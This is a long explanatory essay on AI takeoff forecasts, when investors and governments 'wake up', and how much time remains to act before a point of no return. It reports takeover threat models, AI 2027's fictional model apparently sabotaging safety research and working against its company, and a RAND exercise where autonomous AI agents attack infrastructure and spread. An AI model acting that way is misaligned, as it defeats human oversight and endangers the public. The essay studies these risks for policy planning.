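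The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), models a "benevolent social planner" who decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest. The planner can invest in chips and data centres, in research on hardware and algorithms, or in ordinary capital such as buildings. As in Davidson's model, automation raises output, which can fund further investment. The planner chooses the path that gives a typical household the greatest total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Expanding too quickly costs extra, which discourages the planner from building everything at once.

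In the standard version, the planner has perfect foresight. It knows from the first day how much effective compute full automation requires and what it will be worth, so the model has no wake-up. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), explains that investment comes before AI generates much value because the planner anticipates the returns. This investment may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. With the default settings, the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI called this result unrealistic and advised against reading the outputs as precise predictions.

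Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal investment in 2025 even higher, at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion. The optimum is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work could capture much of that value. A huge investment can pay for itself if it brings full automation forward by even a few years.

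Potlogea and Ho then tried to lower the figure. They first assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, since competitors can copy ideas, but this barely changed investment in 2025. They also made investors uncertain about how much AI could do, with a 50% chance that it could never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could eventually do them all. With both changes, optimal investment fell to about 15% of world output.

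This uncertainty is the closest equivalent to a wake-up in GATE. The planner revises its beliefs as it observes what AI can do, so automation beyond 30% would show it that the optimistic case was true and give it a reason to invest more. Unlike Davidson's switch, this increase in investment would result from what the planner had learned and the returns it now expected.

One reading of the gap between GATE and actual spending is that investors have not woken up. Potlogea and Ho thought their results were at least some evidence that the world was investing too little, and they listed psychological explanations, such as a tendency to assume that life will go on as normal or to copy others. This reading contradicts talk of an AI bubble, which implies that the world was investing too much.

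GATE also leaves out obstacles that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho mention future regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits and the unknown cost of automating physical work. GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task, but many tasks would also need robots. The model calculates the best investment for society as a whole, which may be a bad bet for a company that has to earn its money back from customers. It also excludes harm from AI, so the investment it calculates is optimal only if AI is safe. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the case for more investment has to be weighed against such harm.

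Some of the gap could come from the calculation itself. GATE searches for the best investment path by improving it in small steps, and this search can go wrong. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists.

Ordinary caution may also explain a good deal. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will build a larger system, release products and see what these earn before deciding on the next step. Larger projects also take longer, so the evidence arrives more slowly. Such investors may be fully alert to what AI could become, but their spending will never jump to a quarter of world output.

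GATE is therefore weak evidence that investors are failing to take AI progress seriously. The announcement's figures imply that actual investment was around 0.2% of world output, about one seventy-fifth of the 15% that is optimal in the model even for an investor who gives full automation only a 50% chance. That much doubt cannot explain the gap. Either investors gave full automation a far lower chance, or they faced obstacles that the model omits, and GATE's results cannot show which. Wachter and Wachter instead start from actual investment and infer how large a productivity boom investors expect.

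### The 2025 revision and its forecast for 2026

Davidson's assumptions about inputs were also out of date by early 2025. A revision published that year kept his model but used newer measurements from Epoch AI. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold under the original settings. This change alone moved the model's forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

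The revision also lowered the requirement for AGI, based on what AI could already do. It estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and were built with about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute. If full automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of tasks, AGI would need about 2 × 10³² operations instead of 10³⁶, only twice what Davidson had thought necessary for 20% of tasks. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and combining it with the other change gave late 2028. The headline forecast was about 2030, with an aggressive scenario of 2026 and a conservative one of 2035.

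The estimate of 2.5% had little direct support. In tests by the AI evaluation organisation METR, the best models of late 2024 scored about as well on research engineering problems as human experts given roughly four hours. That result is hard to convert into a share of all the work that AI researchers do. The revision used a range of 1% to 10% and allowed for a true figure as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%. But other forecasters got similar dates. With newer data, Davidson's model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), while GATE's median settings give 2034.

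Twelvefold growth is about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, well above the 0.7 that Davidson expected even in the first years after wake-up. Most of the excess came from algorithms, so it doesn't show that investors had already woken up. Spending on the largest training runs was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Davidson had assumed that spending would roughly double every year before wake-up and grow 2.6-fold a year after it. The measured growth is nearer to the faster rate, but the two rates are too close to tell from it whether wake-up had happened.

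The revision placed wake-up between 2025 and 2028, when AI can automate 20% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model switches to wake-up when AI can automate 6% of tasks in the whole economy. In his simulations, AI reached both thresholds at about the same time, which is presumably why the revision treated them as equivalent. But an AI company could automate a fifth of its own research, perhaps mostly programming, while AI remained far from being able to do 6% of the world's cognitive work. The company's staff would know, but an investor or government minister might have little evidence of it.

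The revision also changed what happens at wake-up. In its central scenario, most of society, including the public, regulators and investors, wakes up to AGI in 2026, and some industries have mass layoffs that people attribute directly to AI. According to a footnote, Davidson had meant only investment, but on a larger scale, with trillions of dollars going into the whole AI supply chain. Companies had announced hundreds of billions by early 2025.

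None of this affects the pace of progress in the revision's year-by-year scenarios, which come from a spreadsheet with growth rates set in advance. In the central scenario, the growth of computing power slows from 2025 because training runs would otherwise become too expensive. "Wake-up" in these scenarios is a label for a level of automation. The revision did test the effect of investment in Davidson's full model, where raising the growth of spending on chips after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year shortened takeoff by only about four months.

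The forecast for 2026 was at best partly right. In August of that year, the AI Futures Project reviewed its earlier predictions and judged that there had been "some degree of AGI wakeup" in China and across the world. It had expected the Chinese government to combine and prioritize the country's AI projects, but saw no sign of this. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although its forecasters felt that AI had become much more prominent over the year and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. Investors and governments may have woken up more than the general public, but that is weak evidence that most of society did.

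### No wake-up step in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's own model, released in December 2025 and revised since, has no wake-up step. It forecasts how quickly AI will automate AI software research, starting with programming and then the choice of experiments. It leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, so it has no feedback loop in which AI increases wealth and greater wealth leads to more spending on AI.

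The forecasters replace Davidson's switch with projections of the leading AI company's computing power and human workforce. They expect companies to run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. The AI Futures Project told a reader that both computing power and the workforce grow more slowly in the later years of the model. Davidson's model has the opposite pattern, with investment growing slowly at first and then faster. Slowing growth is a reasonable assumption for someone who thinks the surge in investment has already begun.

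These projections affect the forecast less than assumptions about research do. The December model's median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was about five years later than in the group's April 2025 model. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff accounted for roughly one of those years, and a smaller assumed effect from AI's early help with research accounted for two.

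The August 2026 version includes a simple forecast based on "coding uplift", or how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. He assumed that the uplift minus one, which is the part AI adds, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. Kokotajlo had already reached a similar forecast by a different method in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where he moved his estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028.

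This calculation leaves out investors, though the five-month doubling time would hardly continue if they stopped paying for larger systems. Elsewhere, the August version uses revenue only to estimate how capable AI must become to replace programmers, not to work out how much companies can afford to spend. The projections of computing power had not changed since December, even though one of the forecasters had come to expect more capital spending. If investors wake up further, someone has to revise the projections by hand.

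The same is true if governments or companies wake up to the danger. In August the group clarified that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible and governments don't intervene to slow it down. Its members had not been consistent about this before. But the new version explicitly simulates the training of the leading company's models, which makes it possible to add a restriction and calculate the delay.

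*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest takeoff model to test a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it in their own research. In the takeoff model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and the 14-day wait to which Anthropic had committed delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

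In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) said that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The project's model can estimate how much time such an agreement would gain, but the user has to decide whether anyone will be alarmed enough to sign it.

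## Takeoff speed and the time left to decide

A government that wakes up to the danger of AI still needs time to act. The decision window is the time between wake-up and the point of no return, minus the delay before institutions can do anything:

decision window = date of the point of no return − date of wake-up − institutional delay.

A negative result means the measure arrives too late. The result also depends on who is deciding and what they want to do. A company can stop a training run within days, while a treaty may take a decade, so the same wake-up can leave plenty of time to stop a run but too little to agree on a treaty.

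### The point of no return

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that people trying to prevent an AI takeover should plan around the day they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, rather than the day AI systems gain political power. This point of no return might come years before an AI governs anybody, and also before economic milestones such as world output doubling in four years. He had career planning in mind. If the point of no return is eight years away, a plan that takes ten years to produce results is useless, even if the takeover itself is twenty years away.

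He gives three examples. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AI and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to make it share human goals. Competitors will soon build their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The AIs may need years to take over, but nobody can stop them any more. In the second, fairly weak AIs spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down, while safety research falls behind. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made politics so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects can take the risk seriously.

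These examples fall at very different points in Davidson's model. A confined superhuman AI would come at the end of takeoff, while the political blockage could happen in the middle. With persuasion tools, the point of no return could come before takeoff begins, and they might cause this by preventing governments from ever waking up to the danger. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. That would put the point of no return late in takeoff, but only if people keep their influence until AI is strong enough to take it from them.

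Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. The formula uses a single date, so it makes the deadline look sharper than it probably is. If the decline is gradual, a measure taken after the deadline still does some good, and one that meets the deadline may do less good than it would have done a few years earlier.

### A worked example

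The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The act entered into force in August 2024, about 3.3 years later, and its first prohibitions applied six months after that.

Suppose a government wakes up when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, it needs 3.3 years to pass a law, and the point of no return is full automation. The decision window is then the length of takeoff minus 3.3 years. In the *Monte Carlo analysis* of Davidson's model, takeoff lasts 0.8 years at the 10th percentile, 2.9 at the median and 12.5 at the 90th. The table shows the resulting windows in years, first under these assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

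| Assumption | Fast takeoff (10th percentile) | Median takeoff | Slow takeoff (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | −2.5 | −0.4 | 9.2 |
| Wake-up when AI can do 20% of AI research | −1.7 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Point of no return a year before full automation | −3.5 | −1.4 | 8.2 |
| Institutional delay of one year | −0.2 | 1.9 | 11.5 |

Under the starting assumptions, the law comes too late in more than half of the simulations. The median simulation misses the deadline by about five months, but this figure should be given little weight, because the median takeoff of 3.6 years in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* would put the law in force about four months before the deadline. The range is more informative than the median. The fast and slow cases are nearly 12 years apart, so the speed of takeoff matters far more than any likely improvement in how quickly parliaments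 work.

An earlier wake-up helps, though not enough in the fast case. In the simulations, wake-up occurs roughly when AI can do 20% of AI research. Going from that 20% to full automation takes 1.6, 4.3 or 14.6 years at the same three percentiles. Counting from this earlier point adds 1.4 years at the median, so the law is in force a year before the deadline. But this generously assumes that governments wake up to the danger on the same day that the model's investors wake up to AI's value.

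Governments might also wake up later. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson treats 5% annual growth in world output as a sign of something extraordinary, and 20% as a pace people would struggle to keep up with. In the simulations, the median time between the two is 2.4 years. A government that waited for 5% growth and then took 3.3 years to legislate would typically finish almost a year after growth had reached 20%.

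Davidson put the chance at about 15% that AI capable of disempowering humanity arrives while AI still adds less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, though he considered this number especially shaky. Three trillion dollars is also the yearly value of the 6% of cognitive work that triggers wake-up in his model. People who judge AI only by its measured economic effect, and not by demonstrations, would therefore have roughly a one-in-seven chance of not waking up before such AI arrives.

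### Slower takeoff, more warning and earlier AGI

The usual argument for preferring a slow takeoff is that people would see more of its effects and have more time to respond. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the reasoning in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. On this view, AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. If companies release each improvement before the next major advance, the public sees the effects and governments have years to adapt. The opposing view is that the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before the products reach the economy, too fast for governments to follow. A third camp expects shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to hold AI back for a decade or more, even after it can do all of the research.

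Davidson lists other benefits of a slow takeoff in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Safety researchers would have more time to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Progress would also have more time to spread around the world, so a single company or state would be less likely to gain an overwhelming advantage. But early AI systems would also have more time to change the world before AGI arrives, for example by upsetting the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, so detailed plans made beforehand might no longer fit.

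This warning depends on AI's effects being visible, and they can lag far behind its capabilities. Davidson guessed that, if the AI was safe, its actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of tasks, compared with about three years for takeoff itself. In the extreme case, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes control. A law that slows the use of AI without slowing its development could therefore reduce the warning.

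Davidson also argues that if the difficulty of building AGI is fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. In his model, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years.

A slower takeoff is better for people who start taking AI seriously late than for those who already do. Suppose a takeoff that would have run from 2040 to 2043 instead takes two years longer and runs from 2035 to 2040. A government that ignores AI until the 20% milestone, when takeoff begins, gains two years of warning. Safety researchers who already take AI seriously lose three years, because their deadline moves from 2043 to 2040.

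The critic who read the model's code accepted that this follows from the model's equations, but not that it must be true in the real world. It is true there only if, for a given difficulty of AGI, the causes of a slow takeoff are independent of the causes of a late AGI. Bottlenecks could easily cause both. If AI cannot do certain research tasks, and extra AI work on other tasks does little to compensate, then AGI arrives late and takeoff is slow.

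The critic showed this with Davidson's own model, leaving the computation needed for AGI unchanged but widening the effective compute gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷. The critic also made it harder to replace human researchers with AI and removed the option of running a smaller model for longer to get the results of a larger one. These changes made takeoff slower and AGI later in Davidson's model.

Given this objection, the claim does not hold as a general rule. Davidson's result holds when takeoff is slow because the early tasks are easy to automate, but it can fail when takeoff is slow because the later tasks are hard to automate. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff therefore needs to explain why before concluding anything about the date of AGI. Both kinds of slow takeoff leave more time between the 20% milestone and AGI, but they differ in whether people who are already preparing end up with less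 time before AGI.

### Which actors wake up first

The time left to decide runs from wake-up to AGI, and wake-up can itself change when AGI arrives. At Davidson's growth rates, human investment alone takes AI from 20% of tasks to AGI in about eight years if investors have woken up to its value, compared with about 15 if they have not. Governments that wake up to the danger may delay AGI if they act on their alarm, though past disasters suggest they might not.

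Suppose that investors wake up at the start of takeoff and governments three years later. A law that takes 3.3 years would then come into force 6.3 years into takeoff. If takeoff lasts eight years and progress is steady, developers would by then have covered 79% of the distance to AGI (6.3 ÷ 8). They would probably be further along, because AI also helps with the research. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, this help shortens takeoff to about five years, so developers would reach AGI more than a year before the law came into force.

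If governments instead wake up at the start and investors three years later, developers spend three years at the slower pace and only 0.3 years at the faster one before the law comes into force. By then they have covered about 24% of the distance (3 ÷ 15 + 0.3 ÷ 8), and lawmakers can still influence most of what follows.

Whether investors or governments wake up first also affects politics. If investors do, governments have to regulate a rich industry on which many customers and workers depend. Kokotajlo gives this as an example of how money could end the chance to act. It would bring the point of no return forward, an effect the arithmetic doesn't include. But officials may not believe in the danger until they see powerful products in use. If governments wake up first, they face a smaller industry with fewer defenders, but they have less evidence, and a false alarm could make the next warning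 harder to believe. Their concern might also alert investors to what the technology is worth.

Investors seem more likely to wake up first. They can act without anyone else's agreement, and they can see AI's value every day in useful products, while AI's worst dangers may stay hidden until late.

A government can also shorten the time left to decide if it recognizes the military value of AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how a state might use rapid AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Rivals who foresaw this might threaten or attack that state first. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

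### Estimates from 2026

Davidson's takeoff figures date from 2023. Much of the newer evidence is about how quickly AI is taking over AI research, and most of it suggests less time to decide than his figures do.

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

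Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year. In the 3.3 years that the AI Act took, they would grow about two-thousandfold, from 27 hours to roughly 27 years of full-time work. The trend may well not last that long, but lawmakers who began drafting in late 2026 could not assume that their description of AI would still fit by the time their law applied.

Chan and colleagues extrapolated earlier METR data and found that by mid-2028 AI might complete research projects lasting several months. The November doubling time would give a similar date, early 2028, for projects lasting three months. Three months of work is about 500 hours, a little over four doublings from 27 hours.

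They also estimated what might happen after AI can do all AI research. In their model, the quality of AI software, *A*, grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β),

where *c* is a constant, λ measures how much progress extra research labour brings and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up as software improves, because better software supplies more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three areas of AI research, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as in 2026, and a year's worth of progress at the 2026 pace takes about five weeks.

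Even if the point of no return came at that stage, each window in the table would be just a year and a half longer, and the window in the fast case would still be negative under the starting assumptions. But progress might not accelerate like this. In two of the three research areas, the plausible range for λ/β extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The calculation also leaves out shortages of data and computing power, and the time taken by training runs, which can last three months or more.

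Evidence from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, suggests that some acceleration has already happened. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusions.

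The assessment led Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, to expect the full automation of AI research much sooner. He was more cautious about an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating after that point. Extra labour from AI had made research about twice as fast without a matching acceleration in computing power. He took this as evidence that a shortage of computing power was not yet holding research back, though it might later. Even without an intelligence explosion, he expected full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he thought society could not cope with that.

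The countdown to full automation of AI research may already have started. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. That is above the 20% mark used for the earlier wake-up in the table, though the two figures measure different things and Anthropic is only one company. If the countdown started in the summer of 2026, the median simulation would reach full automation in late 2030, and the fast one in early 2028. A law proposed that summer that took as long as the AI Act would enter into force in late 2029.

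In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in extrapolations of METR's data and in real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. At METR's doubling time, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam also found that between June and October, the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and the time left to decide could be years longer than METR's trend implies.

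Growth in effective compute gives an estimate that does not depend on task lengths. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies yearly growth of 1.5 times in computation per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, and rounds the result down to tenfold. At that pace, the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's best guess would take four years, about eight months longer than a law like the AI Act would take.

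Genewein and colleagues also doubt that AGI will bring a single great change, and suggest it may instead bring a series of transformative changes across science and technology. There might then be several decision windows, and a government that missed one could still use the next, unless the earlier change had left it unable to respond.

For people who trust the research trends, the window that opened in 2026 lasts between a year and a half and five years, less any institutional delay. Naam's figures are the best reason to expect a longer one.

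### Preparing before wake-up

Governments have little control over the speed of takeoff, but they can do much of their slow work early. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence appears. If a law is already in place and officials need only 0.3 years to activate it, the windows under the starting assumptions become 0.5, 2.6 and 12.2 years. No other single change considered above leaves any time in the fast case.

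Some proposals would let governments act quickly, such as ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres, tools for checking whether other countries are keeping an agreement, and emergency plans for a loss of control over AI or a sudden disruption of the labour market. Others would help officials see what is happening, such as requirements for AI companies to report how much of their research AI performs and how fast it is progressing.

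A prepared response also needs a trigger. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which observable conditions would force planners to revise their assumptions. Their examples are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Both may be close. A two-week project takes about 80 hours, and at METR's doubling time, the length of task AI can complete would grow from 27 hours to 80 in less than six months. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

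Triggers fail if nobody outside the companies can tell when AI has reached them. Companies have commercial reasons to keep the relevant figures private, as Anthropic's redactions show, and each may hesitate to publish them if its competitors do not. Governments could also misuse powers they hold in reserve. Chan and colleagues note that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours.

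Preparing before wake-up is also politically difficult, because it requires support from people who do not yet take AI progress seriously. Reporting rules and research on verification are easier to justify to them than a power to halt development, because these measures impose a relatively small burden if AI turns out to progress slowly. Reporting might also bring wake-up forward by showing officials, before the effects reach the economy, how much AI research has been automated.

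## Written scenarios and role-play exercises

Davidson's model represents wake-up with only a date and a new set of growth rates. A scenario writer has to decide who learns of which result in which month, how they interpret it and what they do next. Working out these details can expose problems that don't show up in growth rates. For example, a parliament can't be drafting a law about a dangerous system if only a few dozen officials know the system exists.

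### A government project by 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre "somewhere around 26/27 or so" as evidence accumulates. In his scenario, by 2025 or 2026 AI earns large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. Frightening demonstrations follow, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American AI companies may add to the alarm. Scientists and executives come to agree that AGI is close, and then government officials do too.

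In Aschenbrenner's scenario, officials wake up mainly to AI's strategic value, because they conclude that superintelligence will decide wars. They also fear misuse and loss of control, but their main response is to build faster. By 2027 or 2028, the leading companies have merged, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led project, and Congress has appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power. Superintelligence arrives by 2030. The project might slow down for safety if it has a large enough lead over China.

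Aschenbrenner bases this on two precedents, the US response to COVID-19 and the atomic bomb project. In early 2020, the United States went from ignoring COVID-19 to shutting down and spending more than 10% of its yearly output within weeks. The bomb project took much longer to get going. Albert Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, an official committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for research, and the full effort began only in December 1941. A government that became alarmed in early 2027 would act by that spring if it moved as fast as the COVID-19 response, but not until 2029 if it moved as slowly as the bomb project, and by then Aschenbrenner expects AI to be rapidly improving itself.

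He is far more confident that the government will take over than he is about the timing. He leaves open whether officials will understand what is happening a couple of years ahead or only in the middle of it, and expects chaos and stolen secrets if they are late. His estimate of when wake-up will happen also depends on his forecast of AI progress. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this forecast rested on assumptions needing further scrutiny.

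### Separate wake-ups in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which different people wake up at different times. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the world, and a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. The last column of the table gives the time from each wake-up to superintelligence, which arrives in December 2027 in the version where nobody slows down.

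| Who wakes, and when | Trigger | Value or danger | What they do | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American security officials in *Situational Awareness*, around 2026–27 | Revenue, frightening demonstrations, spying | Mostly value | Start a government-led project | About 3 years |
| China's leaders in *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | Hawks warn that China can no longer ignore the race | Value | Begin nationalising AI research and gathering chips at one site | About 18 months |
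| US government, February 2027 | OpenBrain shows officials an AI almost as good as the best human hackers | Value | Raise AI from fifth to second priority and demand better security | 10 months |
| White House, August 2027 | AI is plainly doing most of the AI research | Both, but chiefly fear of China | Tighten export controls and draw up emergency plans | 4 months |
| American public and Congress, October 2027 | A leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against the company | Danger | Protest and issue subpoenas; the White House sets up an oversight committee | 2 months |

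*Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts China's wake-up in early 2027, at about the same time as the United States'. This differs from the date in the scenario itself by more than half a year, which is longer than DeepCent's initial lag.

The public learns of the danger so late because OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself. In early 2027, only the development team, company leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what the newest model can do. Britain's AI safety institute does not, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only released models. Even inside the company, the evidence is ambiguous. Tests suggest the AI may be sabotaging safety research, but each result has an innocent explanation.

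AI 2027 gives a coherent account of how capable people could leave a decision too late. In August 2027, diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but the White House prefers to extend its lead. By October, OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using the new model, but its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Keeping the lead during a pause would then require military strikes on China's project or a treaty negotiated in weeks. Work on such a treaty would have had to start well before anyone in the story was alarmed. If a law took as long as the EU's AI Act, work on it would have had to begin in late summer 2024 for it to be in force before superintelligence.

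The coherence of AI 2027 does not make it likely. If a scenario has ten important steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Extra detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable. AI 2027 presents itself as one of many possible futures and treats everything after 2026 as much more speculative than what comes before. It says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen five times slower or five times faster, which would change the two months between the leak and superintelligence to ten months or twelve days. The authors also chose to have a whistleblower come forward in October, which no trend in computing power implies. If the leak had happened in March, the public would have had nine months before superintelligence.

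### How the predictions had fared by December 2026

China's was the only government wake-up that *AI 2027* predicted would happen by the end of 2026. By the AI Futures Project's own assessment, it happened only in part, without the predicted merger of China's AI projects. The scenario also predicted that by mid-2026 China would be ready to power the world's largest single cluster of AI chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. The prediction looks badly wrong, although it concerned electric power rather than computing capacity.

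The scenario's forecast of AI's commercial value was too low. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in all of 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $17 billion in that quarter alone, and the growth rates it reports imply about $33 billion for the first nine months.

In both scenarios, AI's skill at hacking helps convince the American government to take AI progress seriously, and that skill has arrived roughly on time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed attempt. The network had no active defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. By then American officials had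 already intervened in the release of new models, and Lawfare (October 2026) called the result a *De Facto AI Model Licensing System* in an article's title. There was still no merged national project, though Aschenbrenner does not expect one before 2027.

Progress in automating research has been slower than in the story, where OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, meaning an AI that can do any programming task that the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. The authors thought that AI might by then complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. METR measured the best public models at 27 hours, with 50% reliability. At METR's doubling time, that figure would reach a little under 60 hours by March 2027 and a full working year only in the autumn of 2028. Unreleased models may be ahead, but probably not by a year and a half.

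AI 2027 is set in the year its authors considered most likely when they published it, but they never thought that year was more likely than not, and their median dates were later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 they changed their forecasting model, which pushed its median back by a year and a half. Kokotajlo forecasts an Automated Coder, a similar milestone, for spring 2028, about a year later than in the story. Aschenbrenner's chapter still has its original dates.

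Governments will have more time than they do in the story if AI research is not automated until 2028 and they act no later than their fictional counterparts. In the story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder one month after the American government first takes serious notice. In reality, American officials were already restricting model releases almost two years before the date Kokotajlo forecasts for an Automated Coder. Whether that counts as waking up depends on what the officials had recognised, since a government can restrict a model because it fears hackers without expecting AGI.

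A scenario can also affect the events it predicts, which Sarma and colleagues discuss as a limitation of AGI forecasts. Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read *AI 2027*. The critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that readers broadly took it far more as a warning about competition with China than about unsafe AI. If so, a story meant to alert people to the dangers of unsafe AI may have strengthened the case for racing, though one politician's remark is weak evidence for that.

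### Role-play exercises

In a role-play or tabletop exercise, the organisers describe a crisis and the players decide what to do as ministers, generals or company executives, so the decisions come from people other than the scenario's author. About 25 such exercises informed *AI 2027*, so they cannot independently confirm it.

The research organisation RAND has published findings from a separate series of exercises called Infinite Potential. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions over about a year, which used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. The players usually act as the senior officials who advise the American President on national security.

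*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the others were analysts. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

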